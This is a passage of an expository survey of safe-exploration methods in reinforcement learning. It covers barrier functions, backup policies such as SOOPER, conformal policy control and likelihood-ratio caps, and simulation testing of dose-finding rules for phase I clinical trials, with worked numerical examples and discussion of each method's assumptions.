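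Some experiments must end in a state from which someone can reset the system. *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* (Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli, 2025) gives the example of a chemical reactor, which operators can often reset only before irreversible reactions begin. The paper's method, which is for systems with random disturbances, estimates the probability that each planned run will be safe and the probability that it will end where a reset is possible. It carries out the run only if cautious estimates of both probabilities are high enough.

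The probability of safety applies to each moment separately, so the chance that a whole run stays safe can be lower. The researchers demonstrated the method on a simulated two-dimensional system.

### Slowing down near the boundary

Engineers can also restrict a controller with a *barrier function*, a number h that is positive inside the safe region and zero at its boundary. One common rule limits how much of h the system may lose in each step:

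next h ≥ (1 − a) × current h

Here a is a fraction between 0 and 1. If a is 0.2 and h is 10, h must be at least 8 after one step and at least 6.4 after two. The system can move quickly while h is large but has to slow down as h shrinks, much as the steps on the dial shrank with the margin.

For the car, the distance to the wall minus the stopping distance is a better choice of h than the distance to the wall alone, which ignores speed. If h were the distance alone, a car moving at 20 metres per second, 10 metres from the wall, would have a positive h but could not avoid a crash. With the stopping distance subtracted, full braking reduces both distances equally, so h stays constant and the car always has at least one action that obeys the rule.

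Finding such a function is much harder for a complicated machine, especially when its motors have limited power. Yang and colleagues say hand-designed constraints are usually too strict and confine the controller to an unreasonably small region. Rabiee and Safari (2025), in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, reduce this problem by combining barrier functions with several backup policies. The system may go wherever at least one backup can keep it safe, and their program trains an additional backup to enlarge that region. They report no violations during training in their example, an inverted pendulum.

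In *Safe and time-efficient exploration in Reinforcement Learning-based control*, Garg, Silvas and Willems (2025) use a barrier function to set the size of each exploratory step directly. For a heat pump that cools the cabin of an electric car, they tuned the target for how far the refrigerant cools below its condensing temperature. A higher target can make the pump more efficient, but it also raises the pressure, which must stay below 21 bar to protect the compressor.

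Their barrier value B grows as the pressure approaches the limit. When the program moves beyond the range it has already tried, towards the limit, the step is:

step = 30 ÷ B

When B is 60, the program can raise the target by 0.5 °C. If B reaches 170, at a pressure 1 bar below the limit, the step would be only 0.18 °C, and the program stops exploring. Each test takes about five minutes because the program waits for the system to settle before taking a reading.

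In a simulation, the researchers compared this method with two that could choose any target from 3 to 40 °C:

| Method | Tests | Hours | Final target (best: 24 °C) | Pressure limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter steps near the limit | 18 | 1.5 | 23.7 °C | Kept |
| Random targets | 25 | 2.1 | 24.2 °C | Broken |
| Most uncertain target first | 22 | 1.8 | 23.5 °C | Broken |

They then ran the method on a real vehicle in a climate chamber, once with a pressure limit of 21 bar and once with 19. The pressure stayed below the limit both times, and the final performance was within 2% of the best possible.

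Garg and colleagues do not prove that the steps are always short enough. The constant 30 is a tuning choice, and they warn that a larger constant could break the limit. They also assume that pressure changes in only one direction as the target rises, and that no test affects the conditions of later tests. The method therefore suits machines that settle after each change, and it does not check whether the system can get back to the safe region.

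### SOOPER: handing control back to a cautious policy

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) introduces SOOPER, which applies the idea of a backup to policies with far more parameters than a heat pump's single target. Engineers first train a cautious policy, called the *prior policy*, in a simulator or on recorded data. A new policy then learns on the real machine, and the prior policy takes over when the new one risks breaking the safety limit.

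Like ActSafe in the first section, SOOPER keeps the expected total cost of harmful events in each run within a budget d. Before each action, it adds up:

cost so far + predicted cost of taking this action and then following the prior policy

If the sum is below d, the new policy carries out its action. Otherwise the prior policy acts. The prediction includes a penalty for uncertainty, which is larger where the program's model of the machine is less reliable.

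Suppose the budget is 10 and the cost so far is 6. (SOOPER also gives later costs less weight, which this invented example ignores.)

| Proposed action | Predicted cost | Uncertainty penalty | Sum | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar route | 2 | 1 | 9 | New policy |
| Untested shortcut | 2 | 3 | 11 | Prior policy |

Earlier in the run, when the cost so far was 4, the sum for the same shortcut would have been 9, so the new policy could have tried it. The data from that attempt would then reduce the penalty in later runs. The new policy can differ greatly from the prior one, as long as switching back would still keep the total cost within the limit.

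The new policy trains inside the learned model, where mistakes do no harm. A simulated run ends as soon as the prior policy would have taken over, and the new policy then receives a conservative estimate of the reward the prior policy would have earned from there. This encourages the new policy to avoid a takeover whenever it can safely do better by itself. A bonus for visiting states where the model is uncertain makes it explore while it learns the task. ActSafe, by contrast, explores first without regard to reward, so it may perform badly until that stage ends.

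Wendl and colleagues prove that, with a probability the user chooses, the expected cost stays within the budget in every run. They also limit how much reward the program loses while learning. Over N runs, its total shortfall compared with the best safe policy is at most proportional to:

Γ^3.5 × √N

Γ measures how much the data could reveal about the machine. If Γ stayed constant, four times as many runs would at most double the total shortfall, halving the average per run. In practice Γ grows with the amount of data, so the average falls more slowly. The formula guarantees that the average approaches zero only if Γ grows slowly enough.

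The proofs require Lipschitz constants and the complexity bound B, which the previous section showed is very hard to find. They also assume that, from every state, the prior policy incurs no more expected cost than the best safe policy would. This is a demanding assumption because the prior policy may take over in states it would never reach by itself. For example, engineers who have tested a cautious driving policy only in the middle of the lane have little evidence that it can recover from a skid.

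Wendl and colleagues first tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks in which the prior policy had learned under slightly wrong physics. In every task, SOOPER stayed within the budget and performed at least as well as every competing method that also stayed within it. In another test, it learned to swing up a pole on a cart using only camera images.

The researchers also trained SOOPER on a real remote-controlled race car, which had to reach a target behind three tyres. The controller acted 60 times a second, and both the motors and the position measurements had delays. The prior policy came from a physics-based simulator. In five training sessions, SOOPER kept the average cost within the budget and earned about twice the prior policy's reward.

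These results are encouraging, but the proofs do not fully cover the program that produced them. The program used a group of neural networks as its model and estimated uncertainty from how much their predictions disagreed. Networks trained on the same data can agree and all be wrong, in which case the penalty would be too small. Wendl and colleagues report, however, that the estimates were reliable in practice.

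### Safe equilibrium exploration

At every stage, *safe equilibrium exploration*, a method by Yang and colleagues, works out exactly which states are safe, which SOOPER never does. Its model lists all the states that each action might lead to. A *feasible zone* is a set of state-action pairs from which the system can continue safely for ever, whichever of the listed outcomes occurs.

The method first calculates the largest feasible zone under the current model. It then tests every state-action pair in that zone and uses the results to remove impossible outcomes from the model, including outcomes of actions outside the zone. It repeats these two steps until neither the zone nor the model changes.

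Suppose a cart moves along a track in whole metres and must not go beyond 3. A push from 1 metre takes it to 2. Under the starting model, the same push from 2 metres could take it anywhere from 1 to 5, so the program forbids it. If the Lipschitz constant is 1.5, pushes that start one metre apart must end within 1.5 metres of each other, so the push from 2 must end at 1, 2 or 3. If the cart can safely stay at each of those positions, the program can now allow the push.

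Yang and colleagues prove that the zone never shrinks and that, with a finite number of states and actions, the process reaches the equilibrium described in the first section. Exploration is safe if the starting model includes the true outcome of every action and the Lipschitz constant is not too low. The proof also requires a system without randomness, and the researchers assume they can start a run from any state.

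They tested the method on three simulated tasks. No run broke a limit, but the share of the true feasible zone that the program found varied widely:

| Task | State-action pairs | Rounds | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing an object along a line | 6,355 | 8 | 100% |
| Keeping a pendulum near its resting position | 3,087 | 14 | 52% |
| Steering a unicycle around an obstacle | 35,805 | 10 | 96% |

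The figure for the pendulum may be low either because safe data was not enough to certify the rest of the zone or because the program missed part of what the data could certify. Finding every impossible outcome is another NP-hard problem, so the program uses a faster test that can miss some.

Small changes in the assumptions can stop exploration almost completely. In the first task, the true Lipschitz constant is 1.73:

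| Assumed constant | Share found |
|---|---|
| 1.73 | 100% |
| 1.90 | 100% |
| 2.00 | 1.08% |
| 2.50 | 0.84% |

The cart example suggests why the drop is so sudden. With a constant of 2 instead of 1.5, the push from 2 metres could also end at 4, and one harmful possibility is enough to rule out the push. The program's starting knowledge matters just as much. When the researchers halved the radius of the region where the program already knew the exact result of each action, it found only 0.44% of the zone.

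Yang and colleagues advise starting with a constant that is too high and lowering it until the program finds a reasonable zone, without going below the true value. They could calculate the true value for the first task, but nobody can for most real machines, so lowering the constant is as risky as trying values of B in SafeOpt.

### What works on larger systems

The methods that check individual states have so far worked only on small systems. Moldovan and Abbeel handled grids of up to 5,000 squares, SafeMDP's patch of Mars had 8,400, and GoOSE's largest maps had 22,500. That is enough for a slow rover on a map, but a drone's state includes its position, angles and speeds, which take about 12 numbers to describe. If each number can take only ten values, the drone has a trillion possible states.

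Safe equilibrium exploration has the same difficulty. In the worst case, its computing time grows with the cube of the number of state-action pairs. Yang and colleagues suggest replacing the lists with neural networks, which could handle far more states. But the program would then only approximate the feasible zone, and the current proof would no longer guarantee safety.

SOOPER can learn from three 64-by-64-pixel images at a time because it never lists the states. But engineers have to supply a good prior policy and trust the model's estimates of its own uncertainty. Someone also has to return the machine to a starting position after each run, which can't be counted on with a rover on Mars. Wendl and colleagues list learning without resets as an open problem, along with safety guarantees that hold for particular states instead of only on average.

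## Limiting how far a learned policy departs from a safe one

A policy sets the probability of every action in every situation, and a learning program may change all of these probabilities at once. Engineers therefore can't limit its step as they would limit a single dial to half a unit per move. They first have to decide what counts as a small change. They can limit how far each action moves, how much weight an exploratory action gets when blended with a safe one, or how much more likely any action becomes.

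### Adding noise to a safe policy's actions

A simple way to explore near a safe policy is to follow it while making small random changes to its actions. *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2012) uses this idea in an algorithm called PI-SRL (policy improvement through safe reinforcement learning). The algorithm first records what a trusted baseline policy does in many states. In a familiar state, it takes the action stored for the nearest recorded state and adds noise of width σ. In an unfamiliar state, the baseline policy takes over until the system returns to a familiar one.

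A state is familiar if its distance to the nearest recorded state is at most a threshold θ. García and Fernández set θ to the average distance the system moves in one step under the baseline policy. If a robot moves half a metre per step on average, any position within half a metre of a recorded one counts as familiar.

After a run that scores within 5% of the best so far, the program keeps the noisy actions that turned out better than expected. It also records the unfamiliar states from that run, so the familiar region shifts as the policy improves.

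The width σ limits the typical change to an action but not the largest one. The noise follows a normal distribution, so about 0.3% of actions move by more than three times σ. In a run of 100 steps, the chance of at least one such action is 24%.

García and Fernández tested PI-SRL on four simulated tasks. In one, the program had to steer a car around an obstacle and into a garage, with steering commands from −1 to 1. The table gives averages over ten repetitions of 500 attempts each.

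| Noise width σ | Collisions in 500 attempts | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Same as the copied policy |
| 0.0009 | 0 | Slightly better |
| 0.09 | 78.8 | Best |
| 0.9 | Many more | Worse than with 0.09 |

The best performance came with collisions in about 16% of attempts. The baseline policy took a longer route around the obstacle, and the program found a shorter one on the other side.

The second task was to balance a pole on a cart. With the noise width that gave the best results, the program failed 126 times in the first 4,000 attempts and 117 times in the next 8,000. Failures became rarer because the familiar region shrank towards the upright position, away from danger. In the other two tasks, hovering a helicopter and managing a company, low noise caused no crashes or bankruptcies but brought little improvement. The program's best policies in these two tasks came from noise levels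 that caused some crashes or bankruptcies.

PI-SRL has no safety guarantee once it starts adding noise. The familiarity threshold measures how close a state is to past experience, which is a poor guide to how close it is to harm. If the familiar region borders a wall, one noisy action can hit the wall before the baseline policy takes over. Unlike the methods with backup policies, PI-SRL does not check beforehand whether the baseline could still recover. It also relies on conditions staying the same. When García and Fernández tripled the random error in the car's steering, the car collided repeatedly even with σ at zero.

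### Blending a safe action with an exploratory one

Khezeli and Bitar (2020), in *Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits*, calculate a limit that comes with a proof. In a *bandit* problem, a program repeatedly chooses an action and receives a noisy reward, and its choice does not affect later rounds. In the linear version, the average reward is a weighted sum of the numbers that describe the action, such as the amounts of several treatments, but nobody knows the weights. The program starts with one safe action, and the average reward of every action it takes must stay above a threshold. It explores by taking:

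action = (1 − ρ) × safe action + ρ × exploratory action

Because the reward is linear, a blend of two actions earns the same blend of their rewards. In the paper's example, the safe action earns 2.24 on average and the threshold is 80% of that, or 1.792. The rewards of any two allowed actions differ by at most 2, so the blend earns at least 2.24 − 2ρ. This gives:

largest safe ρ = (2.24 − 1.792) ÷ 2 = 0.224

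If the threshold equaled the safe action's reward, ρ would be zero and the program could not explore. For the same reason, the drone in the first section needed an initial controller that performed better than its threshold.

As data accumulate, the program can switch from blending around its first action to blending around the action with the highest lower confidence bound, provided that bound is at least the safe action's reward. Once it has explored enough, it also takes the action it estimates to be best, without blending, if that action's lower bound meets the threshold. In 250 simulations by Khezeli and Bitar, the average reward stayed above the threshold in every round. A competing method that limited only the total loss over time fell below the threshold early on, although it gave up less reward at first.

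Blending the actions of a learned policy and a safe one can be dangerous when their effects are not linear. A car can safely steer left or right of a tree, but averaging the two steering commands would make it hit the tree. Engineers can avoid this by choosing one policy at random for each run, using the learned policy with probability ρ and the safe one otherwise. The average risk across runs is then ρ times the learned policy's risk plus (1 − ρ) times the safe policy's risk.

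Nobody knows the new policy's risk. If the safe policy does harm in 1% of runs, the limit on harmful runs is 3%, and the new policy might do harm every time, then ρ, the probability of using the new policy in a run, can be at most 2 ÷ 99, or about 2%.

### Capping how much likelier an action becomes

A cap on the probabilities themselves allows a larger change without any knowledge of which actions are harmful. Suppose no action becomes more than β times as likely as it was under the safe policy. This holds for the harmful actions too, so:

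new expected harm ≤ β × old expected harm

If the safe policy does harm 1% of the time and β is 3, the new policy does harm at most 3% of the time. The new policy also can't take any action that the safe policy never takes, because three times a probability of zero is zero.

When a run involves several decisions, the cap has to apply to the whole sequence. If each of ten decisions can become three times as likely, a harmful sequence of ten can become 3¹⁰, or 59,049, times as likely. To keep the whole sequence from becoming more than three times as likely, engineers would have to cap the increase for each decision at a factor of about 1.12.

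The calculation also assumes that the situations the system encounters and the risk of each action have not changed. For example, records of safe driving on dry roads cannot be used to bound the harm the same actions would cause on ice.

### Trust regions and rare disasters

*Trust-region* methods are an older way to limit a change of policy. They improve a policy only within a certain distance of the current one, then repeat from there. The best-known version for reinforcement learning dates from 2015. In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) trace the reasoning to a 2002 result that the new policy's risk is at most the old policy's risk plus a penalty that grows with the distance between them.

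Many of these methods measure distance as an average. A common choice is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which takes the logarithm of each action's likelihood ratio and averages it over the new policy's actions. A small average can hide a large change in a rare action. Suppose the safe policy takes a disastrous action once in 100,000 decisions and the new policy takes it once in 500, while all other actions keep their relative frequencies. The divergence is:

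0.002 × ln 200 + 0.998 × ln(0.998 ÷ 0.99999) = about 0.0086

This change would satisfy a limit of 0.01, but it makes disasters 200 times as common. A likelihood-ratio cap of 3 would forbid it.

The limit on the average still provides some protection, because the probability of any event can rise by at most the square root of half the divergence, which here is 6.6 percentage points. That may be enough if a 10% failure rate is acceptable, but not if disasters must stay below one in 10,000.

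Averaging the change over situations has the same weakness. If a car's new policy differs from the old one only on icy bends, and icy bends are rare, the average change is tiny.

Prinster and colleagues object on more practical grounds that nobody can tell in advance what failure rate a divergence limit of 0.01 will produce. Engineers therefore have to try several limits on the real system and count the failures, which exposes the system to the harm they wanted to avoid.

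### Choosing the cap from data

In *conformal policy control*, a method from Prinster and colleagues, the user sets an acceptable failure rate, α, and the program calculates how far a new policy may depart from a safe one. The program takes as input the safe policy, the new policy, and *calibration data*, which are records of past actions and whether each did harm. The new policy can be trained by any method and may be unsafe. At first, all the calibration data come from the safe policy.

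The program combines the two policies by taking, for each action, the smaller of the new policy's probability and β times the safe policy's probability, then rescaling the results to sum to 1. A small enough β gives the safe policy, and a large enough β gives the new one.

Suppose there are three possible actions, A, B and C. The safe policy chooses them with probabilities of 70%, 25% and 5%, and the new policy with 10%, 40% and 50%. Action C causes harm one time in five, and A and B never do. The table shows four combinations of the policies and the risk the program would estimate from 100 invented records.

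| β | A | B | C | True risk | Program's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 70% | 25% | 5% | 1% | 2.0% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 50% | 10% | 2% | 3.9% |
| 2 | 17% | 67% | 17% | 3.3% | 6.5% |
| 10 | 10% | 40% | 50% | 10% | 18.2% |

Rescaling weakens the cap. When β is 2, the three smaller values add up to only 60%, so rescaling them to 100% makes C 3.3 times (2 ÷ 0.6) as likely as under the safe policy. The true limit on the ratio is therefore β divided by that sum.

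The program cannot see the true risk, so it reweights the calibration data. If a combination makes C twice as likely, each record of C counts double. The program also adds an imaginary record in which the next action does harm, and gives it the largest weight that any action could have:

estimate = (weights of harmful records + largest weight) ÷ (all weights + largest weight)

In the example, the 100 records contain 70 of A, 25 of B and 5 of C, and one of the C actions did harm. When β is 0.5, each C record has a weight of 2 and all the weights add up to 100. The estimate is (2 + 2) ÷ (100 + 2), or about 3.9%.

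The search starts with the smallest β and stops as soon as the estimated risk exceeds α. If α is 5%, the program stops at β = 2 and uses β = 0.5, the last value that passed. It therefore accepts a value only if every smaller value has also passed. This order matters because the risk can rise and fall as β grows. If the program instead chose the largest β that looked safe, it would tend to pick one whose estimate was too low by chance.

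The imaginary record also sets a minimum amount of data. If none of n records is harmful and all have equal weight, the estimate is still 1 ÷ (n + 1). A limit of 1% therefore requires at least 99 records, and a limit of 0.1% requires 999.

### Drawing actions from the combined policy

A language model can produce far too many different outputs to list and rescale. Conformal policy control gets around this with *rejection sampling*. The program draws an action from the new policy and accepts it with a probability of:

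β × safe policy's probability ÷ new policy's probability

If the result is above 1, the program always accepts the action. Otherwise it may reject the action and draw again. It carries out only the action it accepts. When β is 0.5 in the example, the program always accepts A, and it accepts B 31% of the time and C 5% of the time. On average, it needs four draws per accepted action.

The program can instead draw from the safe policy and reject some of those actions, which takes only two draws here. Either way, it needs only the two policies' probabilities for the drawn action. A stricter limit requires more computing time but no retraining.

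### What the guarantee requires

If each action counts as either harmful or harmless, and α is below 50%, Prinster and colleagues' theorem gives:

expected harm ≤ α + (1 − α) × ε

Here ε is the average relative change in the chosen β when one record replaces another. If α is 5% and ε is 1%, the limit on expected harm is 5.95%. If ε is 10%, the limit is 14.5%, nearly three times the 5% the user asked for. More data will usually make β less sensitive to one record, but the theorem takes ε as given.

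The safe policy must meet the limit α, and each policy must give a nonzero probability to every action the other can take. The mix of situations must also stay the same, and Prinster and colleagues advise recalibrating if it shifts.

Unlike SafeOpt, the method needs no Lipschitz constant or complexity bound for the outside world. It only requires the combined policy to change smoothly as β varies, which the cap ensures. This is an advantage because engineers know their own policies exactly but rarely know how steeply harm rises.

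The theorem assumes exact weights, but these take too long to calculate once several policies have contributed data. The program instead treats all the earlier policies as one mixture and estimates the largest weight from a sample of actions. If the sample misses an action that the new policy strongly favours, the imaginary record will get too little weight and the risk estimate may be too low.

### Three experiments

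Prinster and colleagues first tested the cautious-to-aggressive search by itself, on GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers to about 4,850 medical questions. Another model had split each answer into claims. The program had to choose a confidence threshold and delete every claim below it, while keeping the average share of false claims within a limit.

A stricter threshold can raise the share of remaining claims that are false. If one of ten claims is false and the filter deletes six true ones, the false share rises from 10% to 25%. The researchers tested 20 limits on this share, from 0.5% to 10%, each with 25 random splits of the data. The average false share stayed at or below the limit for every limit tested, and the filter kept at least as many true claims as two existing methods, often many more.

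In the second experiment, a program chose which records to learn from in three datasets, on robot arm movements, aircraft wing noise and medical spending. The researchers labelled some records as off limits, mostly unusual ones, which a program looking for new information tends to pick. Conformal policy control kept the violation rate at the 20% limit while the program's predictions improved. In some cases, its predictions became more accurate than those of a program with no limit.

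In the third experiment, a small language model proposed sequences of 32 symbols in an artificial benchmark that imitates the design of biological molecules. Sequences that broke the benchmark's rules were useless, and without control their share soon rose above 80%. Conformal policy control kept this share near the chosen limit while the scores still improved. Limits above 60% gave slightly better results than no limit, probably because the model wasted fewer tests on invalid sequences.

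These experiments show that the method can hold a failure rate near a target without prior tuning. They are weaker evidence that it would work in dangerous uses. The failure-rate limits on policies were 20% or more, and a violation led only to a wasted test or an unwanted record. The medical experiment had much stricter limits, but it adjusted a filter on existing answers and did not change how the model wrote them.

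### Average risk and single violations

Conformal policy control, like ActSafe, limits average risk, so single violations can still occur. The harm can even fall entirely on a few people, since a medical program that harmed 1% of patients and no one else would still meet a 1% limit.

The guarantee averages over possible sets of calibration data as well. If the calibration data happen to include too few harmful actions, the program may choose too large a β and exceed the limit for as long as it uses that policy. *Seldonian algorithms*, an older family of methods, address this by guaranteeing that the policy they return meets the limit with a stated probability, such as 95%. But they return a policy only if the evidence is strong enough, whereas conformal policy control can restrain an unsafe policy that someone else has trained.

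Dragazis and Pacchiano (2026), in *Safety by Design*, limit the harm from each decision instead of its average. They study actions on a scale from 0 to 1, such as a dose, where a larger action makes the outcome both more toxic on average and less predictable. Their rule is:

effect of dose × (average toxicity at full dose + κ × √(2 × ln(1 ÷ δ))) ≤ toxicity limit

κ describes how widely patients vary, and δ is the accepted probability that one patient exceeds the limit. Suppose the average toxicity at full dose is 1, the limit is also 1, and κ is 0.5. A rule about averages would allow the full dose, although about half the patients would exceed the limit if they vary evenly around the average. With δ at 5%, Dragazis and Pacchiano's rule allows a dose with at most 45% of the full effect. In their experiments, this kind of rule greatly reduced violations compared with limits on expected toxicity.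 One patient in 20 may still exceed the limit, and the program has to know how the effect grows with the dose.

### When small steps add up

A learning program usually changes its policy more than once. If each new policy becomes the reference for the next step, the caps multiply. In the table, the starting policy has a 1% risk, and each round can make an action at most three times as likely.

| Round | Highest risk, compared with the original policy | Highest risk, compared with the previous policy |
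|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 3% |
| 2 | 3% | 9% |
| 3 | 3% | 27% |
| 4 | 3% | 81% |

Smaller steps only delay the problem. With a cap of 1.1, the risk could still grow almost tenfold in 24 rounds.

Small changes can also add up under the other ways of measuring a step. In PI-SRL, each noisy action that the program keeps becomes the centre for later noise, which is how the car could end up on the other side of the obstacle through small changes. If a program blends in 22.4% of something new five times in a row, only 28% of the original action is left. Khezeli and Bitar prevent this drift by blending only around the original safe action or an action shown by the data to earn at least the original's guaranteed reward.

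Comparing every policy with the original also prevents the risk from multiplying, but it permanently keeps the program close to its starting point. Prinster and colleagues allow either the original policy or the last combined one as the reference. In both cases, each round must meet the same limit α, and the program checks this with records from earlier rounds, including the results of its own recent actions.

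A new reference should be adopted only when there is enough new evidence to justify it. Showing that a risk is below 1%, for example, takes about 300 harmless runs. A policy with a 3% risk has a 40% chance of completing 30 runs without harm. If an engineer treats those 30 runs as proof that the risk is still 1% and allows another threefold step, the next policy may do harm in 9% of runs.

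## Testing a rule before it is used

Thirty harmless runs on a real machine are weak evidence that a rule is safe, but a computer can simulate the same rule thousands of times without hurting anyone. The researcher invents a *truth*, such as a list of doses and the real risk of each. The computer uses those risks to generate random results for simulated patients, and the rule selects each dose from these results alone. Because the researcher knows the truth, they can identify every mistake the rule makes.

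### Choosing the truths and the measures

One invented truth is never enough, because each kind reveals a different mistake. Suppose a trial has five doses and the highest acceptable risk of a dose-limiting toxicity (DLT) is 30%:

| Truth | Risks at the five doses | Mistake it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual rise | 5, 10, 20, 30, 50% | Choosing a neighbour of the right dose |
| Steep rise | 2, 5, 10, 60, 80% | Harming many patients with a single step |
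| Every dose too toxic | 45, 50, 55, 60, 65% | Carrying on when the trial should stop |
| Every dose safe | 2, 4, 6, 8, 10% | Stopping too early |

A full set of test scenarios also places the maximum tolerated dose (MTD) at each dose level in turn. The researcher runs the rule thousands of times on each scenario, adjusts the rule and repeats the runs. Wheeler and colleagues advise recalibrating a model's prior in this way until the trial team is happy with the doses the model recommends.

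Running more simulated trials makes the results more precise. If a rule finds the right dose in 60% of 5,000 simulated trials, the margin of error is about 1.4 percentage points, compared with almost 10 for 100 trials. Running more trials does not help if the simulated scenarios are unrealistic.

Researchers can also choose truths that favor their own design. *Practical recommendations for implementing a Bayesian adaptive phase I design* warns that someone can always find cases in which a particular design beats the others. It recommends comparing each result with a *benchmark*, an estimate of the best accuracy any design could achieve on that truth. The benchmark assumes that researchers know how each simulated patient would react to every dose. In a comparison of designs for two-drug trials by Barnett and colleagues, the benchmark ranged from about 35% on the hardest truth to over 80% on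 the easiest, so a design that is right 35% of the time could be close to the best possible or far below it, depending on the truth.

Another protection is to have a computer randomly generate the scenarios used to test a rule. *A dose-finding design for dual-agent trials with patient-specific doses for one agent* tests its design on 1,000 random scenarios and groups the results by how toxic a key combination of the two drugs is in each scenario.

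The results should include at least how often the rule selects the right dose, what share of patients take doses above the limit, and how often the trial stops early, rightly or wrongly. These figures are usually averages over many simulated trials. Two designs can give the same number of patients too high a dose on average, while one has far more trials in which most patients get too high a dose. The researcher therefore also needs a measure of the worst trials. *An adaptive gBOIN design with shrinkage boundaries for phase I dose-finding trials* counts the simulated trials in which more than 60% or 80% of patients take doses above the maximum tolerated dose (MTD).

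### How an average can hide a dangerous case

The average risk across patients can look safe while some of them face a very high risk. *Learning for Dose Allocation in Adaptive Clinical Trials with Safety Constraints* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2020) presents a rule called SEEDA that keeps the average risk below a limit. In one simulation, the limit was 35% and the six doses had risks of 1, 5, 15, 20, 45 and 60%. SEEDA begins by trying every dose once, including the one with a 60% risk. The average risk in that first round is 24%, which is within the limit. Over the simulated trial of 900 patients, the average risk was about 20%, but roughly 155 patients received one of the two doses whose risk exceeded the limit.

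An average over truths can be just as misleading. Barnett and colleagues simulated eight designs 2,000 times on each of 15 truths. Each trial had nine combinations of two drugs and up to 36 patients. A design called PIPE looked safest by one measure: averaged over the truths, it recommended an overly toxic combination in 9.2% of trials, while every other design did so in at least 15%. But when all nine combinations were too toxic, PIPE treated an average of 20 patients before the trial ended, which Barnett and colleagues call unacceptable.

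PIPE's low average comes from recommending combinations just below its estimated limit. That protects future patients but does little for those already in the trial. For comparison, a 3+3 trial of the five overly toxic doses in the table above would treat about five patients on average, but would still name one of those doses as the MTD 23% of the time.

In this scenario, another design, based on a logistic model, correctly ended 93.7% of trials without a recommendation, but treated many patients first. The Waterfall design treated only about five patients per trial but often recommended a harmful combination.

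Researchers can penalize uneven performance by averaging scores with the *geometric mean*, as Barnett and colleagues did when they tuned their designs. For two truths, this is the square root of the product of the scores. A design that is right 80% of the time on one truth and 20% on the other has an ordinary mean of 50% but a geometric mean of 40%, while a design that scores 50% on both has a mean of 50% by either method.

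They tuned the stopping rule separately. For each design, they looked for the loosest threshold that ended at least 85% of trials without a recommendation when every combination was too toxic. For BOIN, which compares the share of patients who had a DLT against two fixed boundaries, this meant barring a combination once the probability that its risk was excessive reached 84%, well below the 95% often used.

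Barnett and colleagues also followed individual trials step by step. Using results from a real trial of two cancer drugs, they prepared one fixed list of patient responses for each combination and gave the same lists to every design. Two designs recommended a combination at which four of nine patients had had a dose-limiting toxicity (DLT). Barnett and colleagues point out that such behaviour is not always obvious from simulation averages.

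### A policy that learned from simulated trials

A computer can use simulated trials to create a rule as well as test one. Yuan (2026), in *Transformer-Based Reinforcement Learning for Phase I Dose Allocation*, used about 845,000 simulated trials to train a policy that chooses doses. The policy uses a Transformer, the kind of neural network behind most language models, to process the results at each dose level, so the same policy can choose doses in trials with 4, 6, 8 or 10 levels.

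Each simulated trial began at the lowest dose and had six times as many patients as dose levels, treated in cohorts of three. After each cohort, the policy could move up one level, stay, or move down one level. Moving down from the lowest level ended the trial. Some of the simulated toxicity curves were steep and others flat, and in 10% of cases every dose was too toxic.

The program received 1 point for a correct final result and lost 1 point for a wrong one. In the main version, it also lost 0.05 points for every DLT. Turning a wrong result into a right one was therefore worth as much as avoiding 40 DLTs.

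Yuan tested the policy on 5,000 new simulated trials and compared it with four standard designs, including BOIN and the continual reassessment method (CRM), which fits a curve to the results at all doses. The figures for the learned policy are averages over five training runs with a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, which controls how much the policy changes after each batch of trials.

| Design | Correct result | Patients above the safe level | DLTs per trial | Trials wrongly stopped |
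|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy, with penalty | 56.1% | 17.7% | 6.5 | 3.5% |
| Learned policy, no penalty | 59.5% | 35.8% | 9.8 | 0.4% |
| BOIN | 58.8% | 28.0% | 8.2 | 0.8% |
| CRM | 59.6% | 28.5% | 8.4 | 0.8% |

Over 100 trials, the policy with the penalty would cause about 170 fewer DLTs than BOIN but give about three more wrong results. It would also abandon about three more trials that should have continued. When an acceptable dose existed, it chose a dose above the MTD in 17.2% of trials, compared with 22.0% for BOIN, so its mistakes were more often on the cautious side.

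Removing the penalty made the policy more accurate, because it tried high doses more often and learned more about them. With a lower learning rate, it reached 60.5% accuracy and put 31.6% of patients above the safe level. But extra exposure doesn't always improve accuracy. The no-penalty policy in the table put many more patients above the safe level than CRM did and was no more accurate.

The one-level cap cannot explain these differences. Both versions of the policy had the same cap, yet one exposed twice the share of patients that the other did. BOIN and the two other standard designs also move at most one level at a time, and only CRM could skip levels. The cap prevents a jump from level 1 to level 6, but it does not limit how many cohorts take level 6 once the trial gets there. That number depends on when the policy raises the dose and how quickly it lowers it.

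The way a trial chooses its final dose can matter more than its design. Yuan kept this step outside the learned policy and used the same statistical rule for every design. Changing mainly how that rule breaks ties raised accuracy by about 10 percentage points, far more than the gap between any two designs in the table. If competing designs use different final rules, researchers may credit a dosing method with an improvement that came from the final rule.

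Yuan concludes that the penalty controls a trade-off between safety and accuracy, but does not claim that the policy is better than the standard designs. With the penalty, the policy's accuracy ranged from 53.8% to 58.1% across the five training runs, while each standard design had only one simulation run. With 8 or 10 dose levels, the penalized policy was less accurate than the standard designs.

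The test trials also came from the same family of scenarios as the training trials, so they could not show how well the policy would work for an unfamiliar drug. Most of the curves had one mathematical shape, and every side effect appeared before the next decision. The penalty discourages harm but doesn't forbid any dose. The policy had no separate rule against overdosing, while the standard designs had their own safety rules. Yuan's point score also favours the policy trained to maximise it, so the score is not a basis for choosing a design for patients.

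### When a trial departs from its plan

In simulations, every cohort has its planned number of patients, but real trials often treat more or fewer people than planned. Park and colleagues found that only 10 of 45 cancer trials kept every cohort at its planned size. One cohort had three patients fewer than planned and another had four more. None of the trial reports explained how or why the changes happened.

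To test the effect of varying cohort sizes, Park and colleagues simulated 5,000 trials in each of nine scenarios, with 30 patients and five doses per trial. Cohort sizes varied at random as they had in the real trials. For both CRM and BOIN, this variation reduced the share of trials that selected the correct dose by less than one percentage point on average, and by at most 2.5 points in any scenario. Changing the size of half the cohorts, twice the rate in the real trials, made little difference.

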